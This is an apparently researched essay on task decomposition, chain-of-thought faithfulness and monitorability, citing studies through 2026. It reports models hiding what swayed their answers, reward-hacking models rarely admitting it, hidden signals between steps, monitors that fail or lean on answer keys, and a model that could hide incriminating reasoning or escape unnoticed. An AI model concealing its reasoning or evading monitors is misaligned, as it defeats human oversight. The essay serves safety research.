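Much of the apparent benefit of using several agents comes from using more computation. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) illustrates this with results from Choi et al. (2025). Across 14 combinations of model and test, a single attempt was right 67.0% of the time on average. Five agents that debated their answers reached 71.5%, while a majority vote on the answers they gave before the debate reached 74.7%.

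Discussion can also make copies of a model more likely to share the same errors. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment with a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, five copies debated multiple-choice exam questions and all gave the same wrong answer on 16.4% of them. With five independent attempts, this happened on only 2.4%. This is a reason to keep contexts separate when several copies work on the same question.

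Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also reanalysed nine published studies. Teams of agents scored on average 4.2 percentage points below single-agent methods that also used repeated attempts or had a comparable budget. Where a study matched the two on a particular resource, such as tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), the difference was only 1.2 points. These averages are weak evidence about decomposition because many of the teams debated a whole question instead of splitting it. He acknowledges that the selection also leans towards sceptical studies.

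A more direct comparison comes from Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*. They gave single models and teams the same limit on thinking tokens, the text a model produces while reasoning. The questions required several facts in sequence. In one design, a planner split the question into ordered steps, and each worker passed its result to the next. In another, workers solved roughly independent subtasks at the same time. A third used two debaters who each answered the whole question. The table shows average accuracy across four models and two sets of questions:

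| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Ordered steps | Parallel subtasks | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 42.0% |

With a limit of 100 tokens, the models could hardly reason. At higher limits, both designs that split the question scored about three to five points lower than the single agent. One of the question sets was built by joining simpler questions, so its questions could be divided cleanly, though the planner had to work out how. When Tran and Kiela removed the token limit and tried several versions of Google's Gemini models, the single agent usually still scored slightly higher than the design with ordered steps.

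They explain the loss with a result from information theory. Let Y be the right answer, C the full text available to a single agent, and M the message that one worker passes to another. Since M comes from C, it cannot contain more information about the answer:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

A model with the full text could write the message itself and then reason from it, so in principle it can do at least as well as the worker who receives the message. This makes precise the earlier objection that splitting loses information. But the argument applies only to models that make ideal use of their information, and real models can be distracted or confused by a long text.

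To test that possibility, Tran and Kiela corrupted the text given to one of the models. The single agent still did better when they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, but the ordered steps did clearly better at 70%. Adding irrelevant sentences did not produce the same reversal. Separate steps may therefore help when the text is badly corrupted, but may not when it is only long or cluttered.

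The individual mistakes illustrate this information loss. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the single agent correctly answered 124 questions that the ordered steps got wrong, while the ordered steps correctly answered 72 that the single agent got wrong. On those 124 questions, the workers tended to consider more people and places but drift away from the conditions in the question. They found the right answer and then lost it before the end 23 times. The single agent typically failed by exploring too little.

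Tran and Kiela also tried prescribing steps inside a single context, telling the model to identify ambiguities, consider interpretations and choose one before answering. This often helped the Gemini models but tended to hurt Qwen3. At the 10,000-token limit, the average was almost the same with the instructions (42.4%) as without them (42.6%). Such steps may add little for a model that already reasons at length.

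### Which tasks gain and which lose

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team on tasks that require tools and repeated actions. In one kind, agents worked independently and the system simply joined their outputs. In another, a central agent assigned the work and reviewed it. The remaining two let agents talk to each other, with or without a central agent. The experiments covered nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The changes in this table are relative to the single agent's score:

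| Task | Single agent's score | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

The average change was close to zero, but the effect varied by task. In financial analysis, different agents could study the news, the company's filings and its operations at the same time, and a central agent could combine their findings. In Minecraft, a single agent made a wall by looking up the recipe, putting six blocks in the grid and crafting it. A team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, but only the third agent's work was necessary, because the recipe took a moment to find and every agent could already see the inventory.

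Kim and colleagues estimate that adding more agents starts to reduce performance once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. If so, teams will lose their advantage on any given task as models improve, though people will also give the better models harder tasks. The threshold is only a rough guide. On office tasks, a single agent's success rate was well above 45%, yet one kind of team still did slightly better. The statistical model behind the estimate explains about 37% of the variation in held-back test data, and a simpler version without measures of coordination explains 36%.

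Some of the large gain in finance could also come from extra computation, as in the debate example. Kim and colleagues matched the maximum number of iterations, not the number of tokens, and they estimate that teams used between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many tokens as single agents.

The paper also reports that independent agents amplify errors 17.2-fold. That figure is an estimate of the extra work that coordination failures cause, not a measure of the compounding in the arithmetic above. Teams failed tasks at about 1.1 to 1.3 times the rate of single agents.

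Splitting up the evidence itself can be especially damaging. In another of Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiments, five copies of Llama 3.1 8B had to choose among four candidates. All five were given the information favouring the wrong candidate, but each was given only part of the information favouring the right one. After discussion, they chose correctly 18.2% of the time, worse than guessing. One copy with all the information was right 92.5% of the time and used about a thirtieth as many tokens. In just 6% of cases, every agent passed on everything that it alone was supposed to contribute. A stronger model might share information better, but Ought's judges had a similar problem when the evidence about a film was scattered through a long review.

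### Chosen and imposed decomposition

A recursive language model uses chosen decomposition, meaning that the model itself decides whether to split the task, where to split it and what to tell each sub-call. In imposed decomposition, designers fix the divisions, or rules for making them, so that people can check each piece, and the model has to comply even if it would do better another way. Ought wanted imposed decomposition, and the success of chosen decomposition is fairly weak evidence about how much worse models would perform with imposed decomposition.

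One reason is that a model that can choose whether to split a task can avoid doing so where it would hurt performance. For example, it may find the relevant paragraph with a quick search and answer directly. A system that has to divide everything into checkable pieces would also divide tasks like planning in Minecraft, where teams did much worse.

Nothing encourages the model to make the pieces suit a human reader, either. A sub-call can receive a passage that would take a person a day to read, far more than Ought gave any of its judges. The method also doesn't guarantee that sub-calls are isolated. The main model can include both the user's question and its own favoured answer in a sub-call, which removes much of the protection that separate contexts are supposed to provide.

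Training could widen the gap. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on 1,000 examples of recursive work, which improved its scores by a median of 28%. If developers then rewarded such a model only for its final answers, it could learn to use messages that work well but are unclear to people. The loan experiment by Farquhar and colleagues showed how two separate steps can come to share a hidden signal this way.

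When a model chooses how to break up a task, it still leaves a useful record. The code shows which sub-calls the model made and what it sent them, and a reviewer can rerun any of them. A long chain of thought has no such convenient places to start checking. Developers who adopt recursive methods for their performance may therefore also make their systems easier to check.

MAKER is a very successful example of imposed decomposition. Meyerson and colleagues argue that giving each call a narrow purpose and little information makes a system easier to audit and gives agents fewer opportunities to collude. A person could check any one of MAKER's moves in seconds, but a program could check all million of them because the puzzle has exact rules. Ought wanted help with questions that no such program can check. For those questions, the pieces are harder to define and the right answer may not win a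 vote.

The losses that Tran and Kiela measured are also imperfect evidence about imposed decomposition, because their planner divided each question to get an answer and didn't have to produce parts that a person could check. Smaller pieces might lose more information, while divisions that people had carefully designed and tested might lose less. Ought's forecast that outcome-based training would "crush" process supervision might suggest a much larger loss than three to five points, but that forecast concerned training, and this experiment compared ways of using already trained models.

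A better test would limit each model call to work that a person could check in, say, ten minutes, and hide the overall question from the calls that answer its parts. Researchers would then run the same reasoning model without those restrictions, on the same total budget, and compare the results on tasks such as policy analysis. Independent experts would have to judge the answers, which would cost much more than counting correct moves in a puzzle.

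## Does answering subquestions separately make reasoning more faithful?

A developer might accept losing a few points of accuracy with a system that answers subquestions separately if its written reasoning were a better guide to how it reached its answers. The main evidence that it can be comes from an experiment that Radhakrishnan and colleagues at Anthropic published in July 2023. They tested a model that wrote out its reasoning only when prompted. Reasoning models do so by default, and most of what researchers know about their faithfulness comes from different tests.

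### The 2023 experiment

The experimenters used a language model that Anthropic had trained to be helpful, built on the same base model as Claude 1.3. They gave it 1,200 multiple-choice questions, 300 from each of four datasets. The questions in HotpotQA (the source of the question about LostAlone and Guster) and StrategyQA need several steps of reasoning. OpenBookQA covers elementary science, and TruthfulQA has questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions.

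"Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning" compares a single chain of thought, answering subquestions in one context, and factored decomposition, which answers each subquestion in a separate context. In factored decomposition, the model can drop or reword its remaining subquestions as answers come back. Once it signals that it has enough subanswers, a final call to the model combines them into an answer.

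No one can directly observe what produced a model's answer, so the experimenters used indirect evidence. In one test, they cut the reasoning short after each step and asked the model for an answer. If the model gave the same answer with very little of the reasoning as it did with all of it, the answer probably didn't depend on the rest. Their score is higher when the answer depends on more of the reasoning.

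In another test, the experimenters had the same model put a mistake into one step in a different context. The model then continued from the altered step and answered the question. They counted how often the answer changed.

The experimenters also tried to bias the model. In some prompts, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked what the model thought. In others, the correct option was A in every worked example. If such a change lowers accuracy and the reasoning contains no mention of it, the reasoning has left out something that affected the answer. The experimenters read samples of the reasoning and found no mention of either bias.

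| Measure | One chain of thought | Subquestions in one context | Subquestions in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by an inserted error | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Change in accuracy under bias, in points | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |

Answering subquestions in separate contexts gave the lowest accuracy but the best result on every test of faithfulness. Accuracy was lower than with a chain of thought by between 3.4 points (on TruthfulQA) and 5.3 points (on OpenBookQA). On OpenBookQA, the model did better without written reasoning, getting 88.0% right when it had seen only example questions with their answers, compared with 85.7% with separate contexts.

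The last row averages two very different results:

| | One chain of thought | Subquestions in one context | Subquestions in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change when the user suggests a wrong answer | −21.3 | −29.1 | −9.2 |
| Accuracy this implies | 64.7% | 56.5% | 72.6% |
| Change when the answer to every example is A | −1.2 | −2.8 | +2.1 |

The second kind of bias hardly affected any of the methods, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues attributed the small gain for separate contexts to noise. The evidence that separation protects against bias therefore comes almost entirely from one kind of hint. With that hint, the protection was large enough to reverse the accuracy ranking of the three methods, moving separate contexts from last to first.

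Answering subquestions in one context did worse than an ordinary chain of thought under both kinds of bias, so the benefit of answering them separately does not come from the question-and-answer format. When the user suggested a wrong answer, a model that saw examples and answered without reasoning lost 16.6 points, less than with either method that reasoned in one context. Each step the model writes with the suggestion in its context may give the suggestion another chance to affect the answer.

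Radhakrishnan and colleagues also report an overall faithfulness score, which is the unweighted average of their measures, each scaled from 0 to 1. By this score, answering subquestions in one context is more faithful than a chain of thought. But the measures cover different things, and the researchers make no claim about which matters most. Someone worried mainly about hidden bias would rank chain of thought above subquestions in one context. Answering subquestions in separate contexts ranks first however the measures are weighted.

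### A hint about the two bands

Suppose a user asks whether LostAlone and Guster had the same number of members and adds, "I think the answer is no." The dataset's answer is yes, but Guster later grew from three members to four, which makes it easy for a model to follow the hint and answer no.

In a single chain of thought, the hint is in the context when the model counts Guster's members. The model might write that there are four and conclude that the answer is no without mentioning the user's opinion. Each statement is defensible, so a reader can't tell whether the model took the question to be about the present day or followed the hint. Answering subquestions in one context has the same weakness, because the hint is still there when the model answers the subquestion about Guster.

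In a separate context, the model sees only "How many members did the band Guster have?" If s is the subquestion, a the subanswer and h the hint, then

P(a | s, h) = P(a | s)

The model is exactly as likely to answer "four" as it would be if the user had expressed no opinion, because the program never passes the hint on.

The hint can still affect how the model words the subquestions. For instance, the model might ask how many members Guster has today, although a reader could notice the added "today". The hint can also affect the final step, where the model sees the original question again and could answer "no" even after being told that both bands had three members. Apart from chance, the 9.2 points still lost when the subquestions were answered in separate contexts must have come through these two steps, but the experiment doesn't show how much came through each.

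A designer could have a program, instead of the model, take the final step by deriving the final answer from the answer to the last subquestion. If the model's last answer is that 3 and 3 are the same number, the program returns "yes". This works only when the last subquestion settles the original one, which is easy to arrange for a question comparing two bands and hard for one about an economic policy.

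Answering subquestions in separate contexts can also block information by accident. In another test, users stated their views before asking about philosophy, politics or research on language processing. A model that ignored those views should disagree with the user half the time. The tested model disagreed 14.7% of the time when it answered subquestions in separate contexts, compared with 4.7% when it used a chain of thought and 5.2% when it answered subquestions in one context.

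Radhakrishnan and colleagues doubt that the reasoning became more faithful in this case. The model had reasoned openly about what the user believed, so there was no hidden influence to remove. Separate contexts probably helped only because the subquestions left out what the user had said about themselves.

### What the tests can establish

If changing the reasoning changes the answer, the answer depends on the reasoning to some extent. In the 2023 experiment, however, some of that dependence may have come from the model following an instruction. The final prompt for factored decomposition stated that the subanswers had been chosen for their accuracy and instructed the model to "defer to them on all matters". The other two methods had no such instruction.

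This could explain part of why answers were clearly more sensitive to cutting the reasoning short only when subquestions were answered in separate contexts. It explains less of the result for inserted errors, because answering subquestions in one context, without any instruction to defer, had already raised sensitivity to those errors from 9.6% to 28.7%. Most of that gain therefore seems to come from the question-and-answer format.

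If the answer stays the same after an error is inserted into the reasoning, that isn't necessarily a bad sign either. In one example, a model was asked what happens when a person sees the full moon, and the inserted error was that the person will turn into a wolf or a werewolf. The model went on to dismiss a supposed link between the full moon and crime as a myth, and correctly concluded that nothing in particular happens. In the test, this result counts against the chain of thought because the answer didn't change. A person who noticed the mistake would also keep the right answer, though ideally they would mention the mistake.

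*RFEval* (2026), a test of large reasoning models, calls this silent correction and finds it more likely on tasks where a model must correct any local error before it can finish. This kind of test becomes harder to interpret as models get better at recovering from errors, because a strong reasoning model could score badly either because it ignores its chain of thought or because it repairs the errors in it.

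Even if a model's answer depended entirely on its written reasoning, we still wouldn't know what led the model to write that reasoning. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an example in which GPT-3.5 chose between two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. The model preferred the woman 74% of the time. When the experimenters swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it preferred the older applicant, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited the applicants' skills and ages but never their gender.

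Answering subquestions in separate contexts wouldn't necessarily prevent unstated bias. If a subquestion asks how suitable a 54-year-old man with certain qualities would be, the new context still includes his gender. The subanswers might then depend on an unstated bias even if the final answer follows from them. A user's opinion about the right answer is much easier to keep out, because no subquestion needs to repeat it.

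The final answer can also fail to follow from the subanswers, as in one published sample. Asked when to watch out for vampires, the model established that in folklore they don't exist, that they are active at night and that the phase of the moon affects them. Its last subanswer was "During a new moon". The model then chose the option "in dark places", which none of the subanswers mentions. It may have connected a new moon with darkness, but it didn't write that down. In other samples, the subanswers supported more than one option, and the model picked one without explaining why.

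The 2023 experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that answering subquestions separately can keep an unwanted influence out of the reasoning, but weaker evidence that the written reasoning describes the influences that remain. Either would help a supervisor. Keeping an influence out works by controlling the model's input, so it would be useful even if the model's stated reasons never became more accurate.

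### How often reasoning models mention what swayed them

Research on reasoning models has focused on whether they report their reasons. The best-known study, Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025), added hints to multiple-choice questions and checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint when it had changed the answer. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Outcome-based training raised the rate a little before the improvement levelled off. Models that learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

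Young repeated the study with 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint that all pointed to a wrong answer. Hints that added text changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had no clear relation to model size.

DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, almost twice the figure from the Anthropic study. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since the earlier test, and that his judge had a broader idea of what counts as acknowledgement. The method of judging certainly matters. Young used Claude Sonnet 4 as his main judge, and compared it with a search for telltale phrases backed up by a panel of three other models:

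| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question give this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

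When the hint is a professor's opinion, the models acknowledge it nearly always according to the phrase search, but about half the time according to Claude Sonnet 4. The phrase search counts any mention of the professor, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the reasoning relied on the professor's view to reach its answer. A chain of thought that mentions the professor and then claims to settle the matter independently could pass the first test and fail the second. The exact percentages are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how each method defines acknowledgment. Under either method, though, some models often fail to acknowledge a hint that changed their answer.

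These rates also ignore how often a hint works in the first place. If hints sway a proportion w of a model's answers and the model acknowledges a proportion f of those, the proportion of all answers with a hidden influence is

w × (1 − f)

Hints swayed Qwen3.5-27B in 44.6% of Young's tests, and it acknowledged the hint in 68.3% of those cases. They swayed Seed-1.6-Flash in only 22.4% of tests, and it acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of those. Seed-1.6-Flash looks much less faithful, but the formula gives about the same result for both models: someone reading the reasoning would miss a swayed answer in about 14% of tests. (This is approximate because the 44.6% and 22.4% figures, unlike the acknowledgement rates, include a sixth kind of hint that only reordered the options.) The 2023 result isn't comparable with these because separate contexts mainly reduce w, how often hints sway the model,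 while the studies of reasoning models measure f, how often the model acknowledges the hints that swayed it.

It isn't clear whether training models to reason has made them more faithful overall. Young cites a study by Feng and colleagues in which reasoning models acknowledged a user's suggestion substantially more often than comparable models without that training. *RFEval*, which edits the reasoning instead of adding hints, finds that reinforcement learning after the initial training can make reasoning less faithful. These findings are compatible because a model may become more likely to mention a hint and also better at reaching the right answer whatever its chain of thought contains.

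Correct answers don't help to identify faithful reasoning. *RFEval* finds that accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient for faithfulness. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026), which uses a different measure, finds no consistent relation between unfaithfulness and whether the answer is right, although the model tended to be less certain of its unfaithful answers. A developer therefore can't infer from a model's high test scores that its chains of thought reliably record how it reached its answers.

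### Faithfulness and monitorability

A monitor doesn't always need a faithful chain of thought. If the reasoning about the two bands mentions that the user expects "no", a monitor can flag the answer as possibly biased even if the rest of the reasoning is invented. A monitor that doesn't understand the subject can also fail even when the chain of thought is perfectly faithful. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) therefore argue, with support from two case studies, that researchers should test faithfulness and monitorability separately (*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*).

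In the first, reasoning models looked for security flaws in computer code. Li and colleagues found a pattern in one model's internal activity associated with identifying a flaw. When they suppressed this pattern, the model changed its verdict in 15 of 59 cases, whereas suppressing random patterns changed it in 5 to 11. This is weak evidence that the reasoning in the text corresponds to something that affects the answer.

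They then asked a jury of three OpenAI models to judge the analyses. The jury had the code, the chain of thought, the final answer and a reference answer, but still did badly. Its verdicts on the first model's analyses exactly matched the human verdicts 42% of the time, whereas calling every analysis correct would have matched them 53% of the time. Across analyses from three models, it recognised only 4 of the 34 incorrect ones. In one case the model wrote that null characters inside a piece of text would make a program reserve too little memory. All the functions involved stop at the same null character, so this flaw couldn't occur, but the jury unanimously accepted the explanation.

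The second study gave the model misleading claims that an expert endorsed a wrong answer. A monitor correctly classified all 22 cases by whether the claim had swayed the model. But the model was swayed in exactly the cases it answered incorrectly, and the monitor had the correct answers, so it didn't need the chain of thought. Most of the chains mentioned the expert, but seven attempts to find a specific place inside the model where the claim took effect all failed, so it is unclear whether those mentions reflect how the model reached its answer.

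Both studies are small, and the jury's failure may be due more to those three judges than to monitoring itself. I think the argument still holds, because it only requires that success on one kind of test is possible without the other property. The second study is a particularly clear warning, since a result of 22 out of 22 would look like excellent monitoring to anyone who didn't check what information the monitor had used.

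A larger experiment with physics questions confirms this danger. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez et al., 2026) collected 237 solutions by leading models and identified the first error, if any, in each. Eight models, including one that had written some of the solutions, then tried to detect the errors. Giving them the correct final answer raised their average score from 0.637 to 0.796, where guessing would give 0.5. They caught many more errors in solutions with wrong answers. They showed no sign of improvement on solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, though there were only 24 of these.

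Yeadon and colleagues then gave the monitors a false "correct" answer. When it matched the conclusion of a faulty solution, the share of these solutions that the monitors flagged fell by 66 percentage points. When it contradicted a sound solution, the share they flagged rose by 58 points, and the monitors usually reported an error in one of the intermediate steps. They were largely comparing the solution's conclusion with the answer they had been given, then finding fault with the reasoning if the two differed.

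Faithful reasoning matters for the kind of supervision Ought wanted, where nobody has a correct answer to compare with. Uesato's model wrote that there are two days in a day and still got the right number of face masks. A monitor that mostly checks the conclusion will miss this kind of error. Splitting the solution into self-contained questions might help, because someone asked only how many days there are in a day doesn't see a conclusion that could influence them. However, the 2023 experiment didn't include a monitor, so it doesn't show whether factored reasoning is easier to check.

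### Repeating the comparison on current models

A limited search found no repeat of the 2023 comparison on reasoning models. The closest is an experiment by Luo and colleagues, who wrote their own version of factored decomposition and tried it on three recent models, Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-12B. They used 100 questions designed to bring out social biases. A typical one describes two women on a conference panel, one of whom uses a wheelchair, and asks which knew her material.

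They measured faithfulness in two ways. First, they changed each fact in a question to see how much it affected the answers, and compared this with how often the explanations cited the fact. The correlation between the two would be 1 if the explanations gave each fact its proper weight. Separate contexts raised the correlation from 0.78 to 0.83, 0.73 to 0.78 and 0.62 to 0.72 for the three models. Second, they measured how much an explanation helped another model predict the answers to related questions. This rose slightly for the two Qwen models and fell for Gemma. The uncertainty ranges overlap in every comparison, so separate contexts may have made no difference.

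For Qwen3.5-27B, Luo and colleagues also counted the facts that strongly affected the answers but rarely appeared in the explanations. There were 12 with ordinary prompting, and answering subquestions in separate contexts didn't reduce the number. This would be expected if the subquestions included the biasing facts, as in the nursing example. The experiment used different questions and measures from the 2023 experiment and didn't test answering subquestions in one context. Still, it suggests that the large benefit against bias from a user's opinion may not extend to biases from the facts of the case.

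A proper repeat of the experiment would give one reasoning model the same questions under all three methods, with the same limit on total reasoning. The questions would have to be too hard for the model to answer without writing anything down. Either all or none of the final prompts should include the instruction to defer to the earlier reasoning, so that obedience to it isn't counted as faithfulness. It would also be worth leaving the original question out of the final prompt in one version.

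Half the biased questions could include a user's opinion, which a subquestion can leave out, and half could include a biasing fact that the subquestions are likely to need. The experimenters would ask each question several times without the bias to measure how often the answer changes by chance. They would then report how often the bias changed the answer and how often the model's reasoning mentioned the bias. With separate contexts, this reasoning would include the model's chain of thought for each subquestion, an issue that didn't arise in the same way in 2023.

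To measure monitorability, researchers would give a monitor the full record from each method, without the correct answers, and ask it which answers the bias had changed. The test should include cases where the model gives the suggested answer even without the suggestion. Otherwise the monitor could do well just by flagging answers that agree with the user, as a simple rule did in the study by Li and colleagues.

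The experiment should also include an alternative that takes less compute. Luo and colleagues propose one that doesn't split the question. The model answers once, a second model deletes every fact or opinion that the explanation didn't rely on, and the first model answers the shortened question in a fresh context. On questions that included a user's hint, this raised the correlation between what mattered to the answer and what the explanation cited from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen3.5-9B and from 0.34 to 0.92 for Gemma-4-12B. They didn't try factored decomposition on those questions. If deleting the hint works as well as answering every subquestion separately, a developer who only wants to keep a user's opinion out of the answer has little reason to use decomposition.

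## How long will chains of thought stay readable?

Faithfulness tests and CoT monitoring both depend on the model writing out its reasoning in words a person can follow. At the end of 2025, that looked like a fairly safe assumption. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which writes less before it answers than its predecessor and has much more control over what it writes. People can still read most of its reasoning, but OpenAI says that a few more changes like this one would seriously weaken the company's ability to detect misbehaviour.

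### Why hard reasoning has to be written down

The best reason to expect readable reasoning is still that a Transformer can carry out only a limited number of dependent steps in a single pass through its layers, and needs to write text to do more. Korbak and colleagues compare the chain of thought to working memory. Similarly, a person multiplying two long numbers can hold a few intermediate results in their head but eventually needs paper.

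Korbak and colleagues also claim that people can understand this text, because models first learn language from human writing and mostly go on using words as people do. They call the two claims together the "externalized reasoning property". Only the claim about memory follows from the architecture. The claim about understanding is an observation about how developers currently train models, and nothing in the architecture stops a model from giving words private meanings.

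The safety argument also assumes that dangerous acts are difficult. For example, a model would need a long plan to escape from a company's computers unnoticed, and at least part of that plan would have to appear in the text. Korbak and colleagues think this is likely for many of the most severe risks, but they call it an open question. Once people routinely trust agents with important tasks, an action that takes very little reasoning could do serious harm. A model could also write out the difficult but innocent part of its reasoning and do the incriminating part without writing it down.

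The argument gets weaker as models get better at thinking without text. Once a model learns to do a task in a single pass, it no longer has to write out its reasoning.

### How much can happen between two words

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) makes the argument quantitative using opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest computation a system can carry out without producing a readable intermediate step.

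Depth counts only the steps that have to happen one after another. To add eight numbers, a machine can add four pairs at the same time, then add the four results in two pairs, then add the last two. That is seven additions but a depth of three. Adding n numbers this way takes about log₂ n rounds. The depth of a neural network is the smallest number of rounds in which any circuit of reasonable size could compute the same thing. Finding the best circuit is usually infeasible, but any such circuit gives an upper bound on the depth.

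Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models, treating every token as readable. For the largest, with 27 billion parameters, the bound is

11,322 + 20 × log₂ T

where T is the number of tokens in the context. With 131,072 tokens, log₂ T is 17, so the bound is 11,662. For the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, it is 4,490 at that model's maximum length. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps to the bound for the largest model, so a long prompt gives it hardly any more room for hidden sequential reasoning than a short one.

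These figures are upper limits on the possible computation, and a model may not be able to use all of it well. They are more informative for comparing designs. In the table, L is the number of layers, D is the size of the list of numbers passed between layers, and C is the number of reasoning steps before the answer. The formulas omit constants.

| Design | Opaque serial depth | What sets the limit |
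|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Transformer | L × (log T + log D) | One pass through the layers, however long the chain of thought |
| Recurrent network, which carries a hidden state from token to token | (L + T) × log D | The length of the text |
| Transformer that reasons in unreadable lists of numbers ("latent" reasoning) | L × C × (log T + log D) | One pass, multiplied by the number of reasoning steps |
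| Model with an unreadable memory that lasts between queries | No bound in these terms | How often the model has read and rewritten its memory |

If the largest Gemma 3 model did 1,000 steps of latent reasoning instead of writing 1,000 tokens, the bound on its depth would rise from about 11,700 to about 11.7 million. Some design changes lower the bound. In a mixture-of-experts model, only some parts of each layer work on a given token. An automatic calculator calculated a depth of 4,096 for one such model, compared with 11,268 for a Gemma model with a similar number of active parameters.

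This depends on which steps count as readable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave that to whoever does the calculation. They suggest testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the text alone, and considering what training has rewarded. They think outcome-based training has so far shaped chains of thought less than human writing has, but that this could change if developers do much more of it. A low opaque serial depth therefore shows that a model has to write things down, but other evidence is needed to show that people can understand what it writes.

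### How OpenAI tests monitorability

The first of those checks is roughly what OpenAI's test suite does. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations with 24 test environments between them. In each, a second model reads what the tested model wrote and answers a question about what it did. There are three kinds:

- In an intervention test, the experimenters change something in the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to tell whether the change affected the answer.
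- In a process test, the task has only a few possible solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires certain theorems. Experts list the solutions in advance, and the monitor has to identify the steps that the model took.
- In an outcome-property test, the experimenters can measure some property of the result, such as whether a program cheats its tests, and the monitor has to predict it.

OpenAI summarises the results in a score called g-mean². In its simplest form, which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) also uses, it is the share of real cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases that it correctly leaves alone. Suppose a monitor flags 80 of 100 runs in which the model cheated, and wrongly flags 10 of 100 in which it didn't. Its score is

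0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72

A monitor that flags everything scores 0, because it clears no innocent runs. One that flags half of all runs at random scores 0.25.

Intervention tests are harder to score because nobody can tell which individual answers the hint changed. Suppose a model chooses option C in 20 of 100 runs without a hint and in 60 of 100 with one. The hint probably accounts for 40 of those 60 answers, but they could be any 40. If the monitor flags 30 of the 60, the scoring method counts all 30 as among the 40, the most favorable assumption, for a detection rate of 30/40, or 75%. If the monitor also clears 90% of the runs it should clear, its score is 0.75 × 0.90, or about 0.68.

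*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) notes that this detection rate is only an upper limit. In the worst case, 20 of the 30 flags fell on answers the model would have given anyway, so the monitor caught only 10 of the 40 and its score should be about 0.23. Running the test more often doesn't narrow the gap between this worst case and the upper limit. A rising score on these tests is therefore good but incomplete evidence that monitors are catching more.

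The score can also stay almost the same when a monitor's detection rate changes. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) compares explicit and implicit nudges towards an answer. In one setting, the monitor's detection rate was 11 percentage points higher for explicit nudges, but the monitor also raised more false alarms, so the two scores were almost the same, at 0.486 and 0.496. Someone deciding whether to rely on a monitor therefore needs its detection and false-alarm rates as well as its score.

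In December 2025, OpenAI found that most leading reasoning models were fairly but not perfectly monitorable. But monitorability was very low on one test, which checked whether a model was trying to please the user. In almost every setting, a monitor that read the chain of thought did much better than one that saw only the model's actions and answers. Models were also easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer.

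OpenAI had worried that reinforcement learning might gradually make chains of thought less informative. In two of its large training runs, monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little. Two runs can't show what much more training would do, and later findings are mixed. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports that monitorability falls when developers reward the wrong thing, while *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) concludes that training for efficient reasoning need not reduce it.

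In the 2025 experiments, OpenAI also trained models of different sizes and found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can perform about as well as a larger one that reasons briefly, and be easier to monitor. The smaller model uses more computation, and the developer may have to accept slightly worse performance. OpenAI calls these drawbacks a "monitorability tax". The size of the tax is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once.

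### How much control models have over their reasoning

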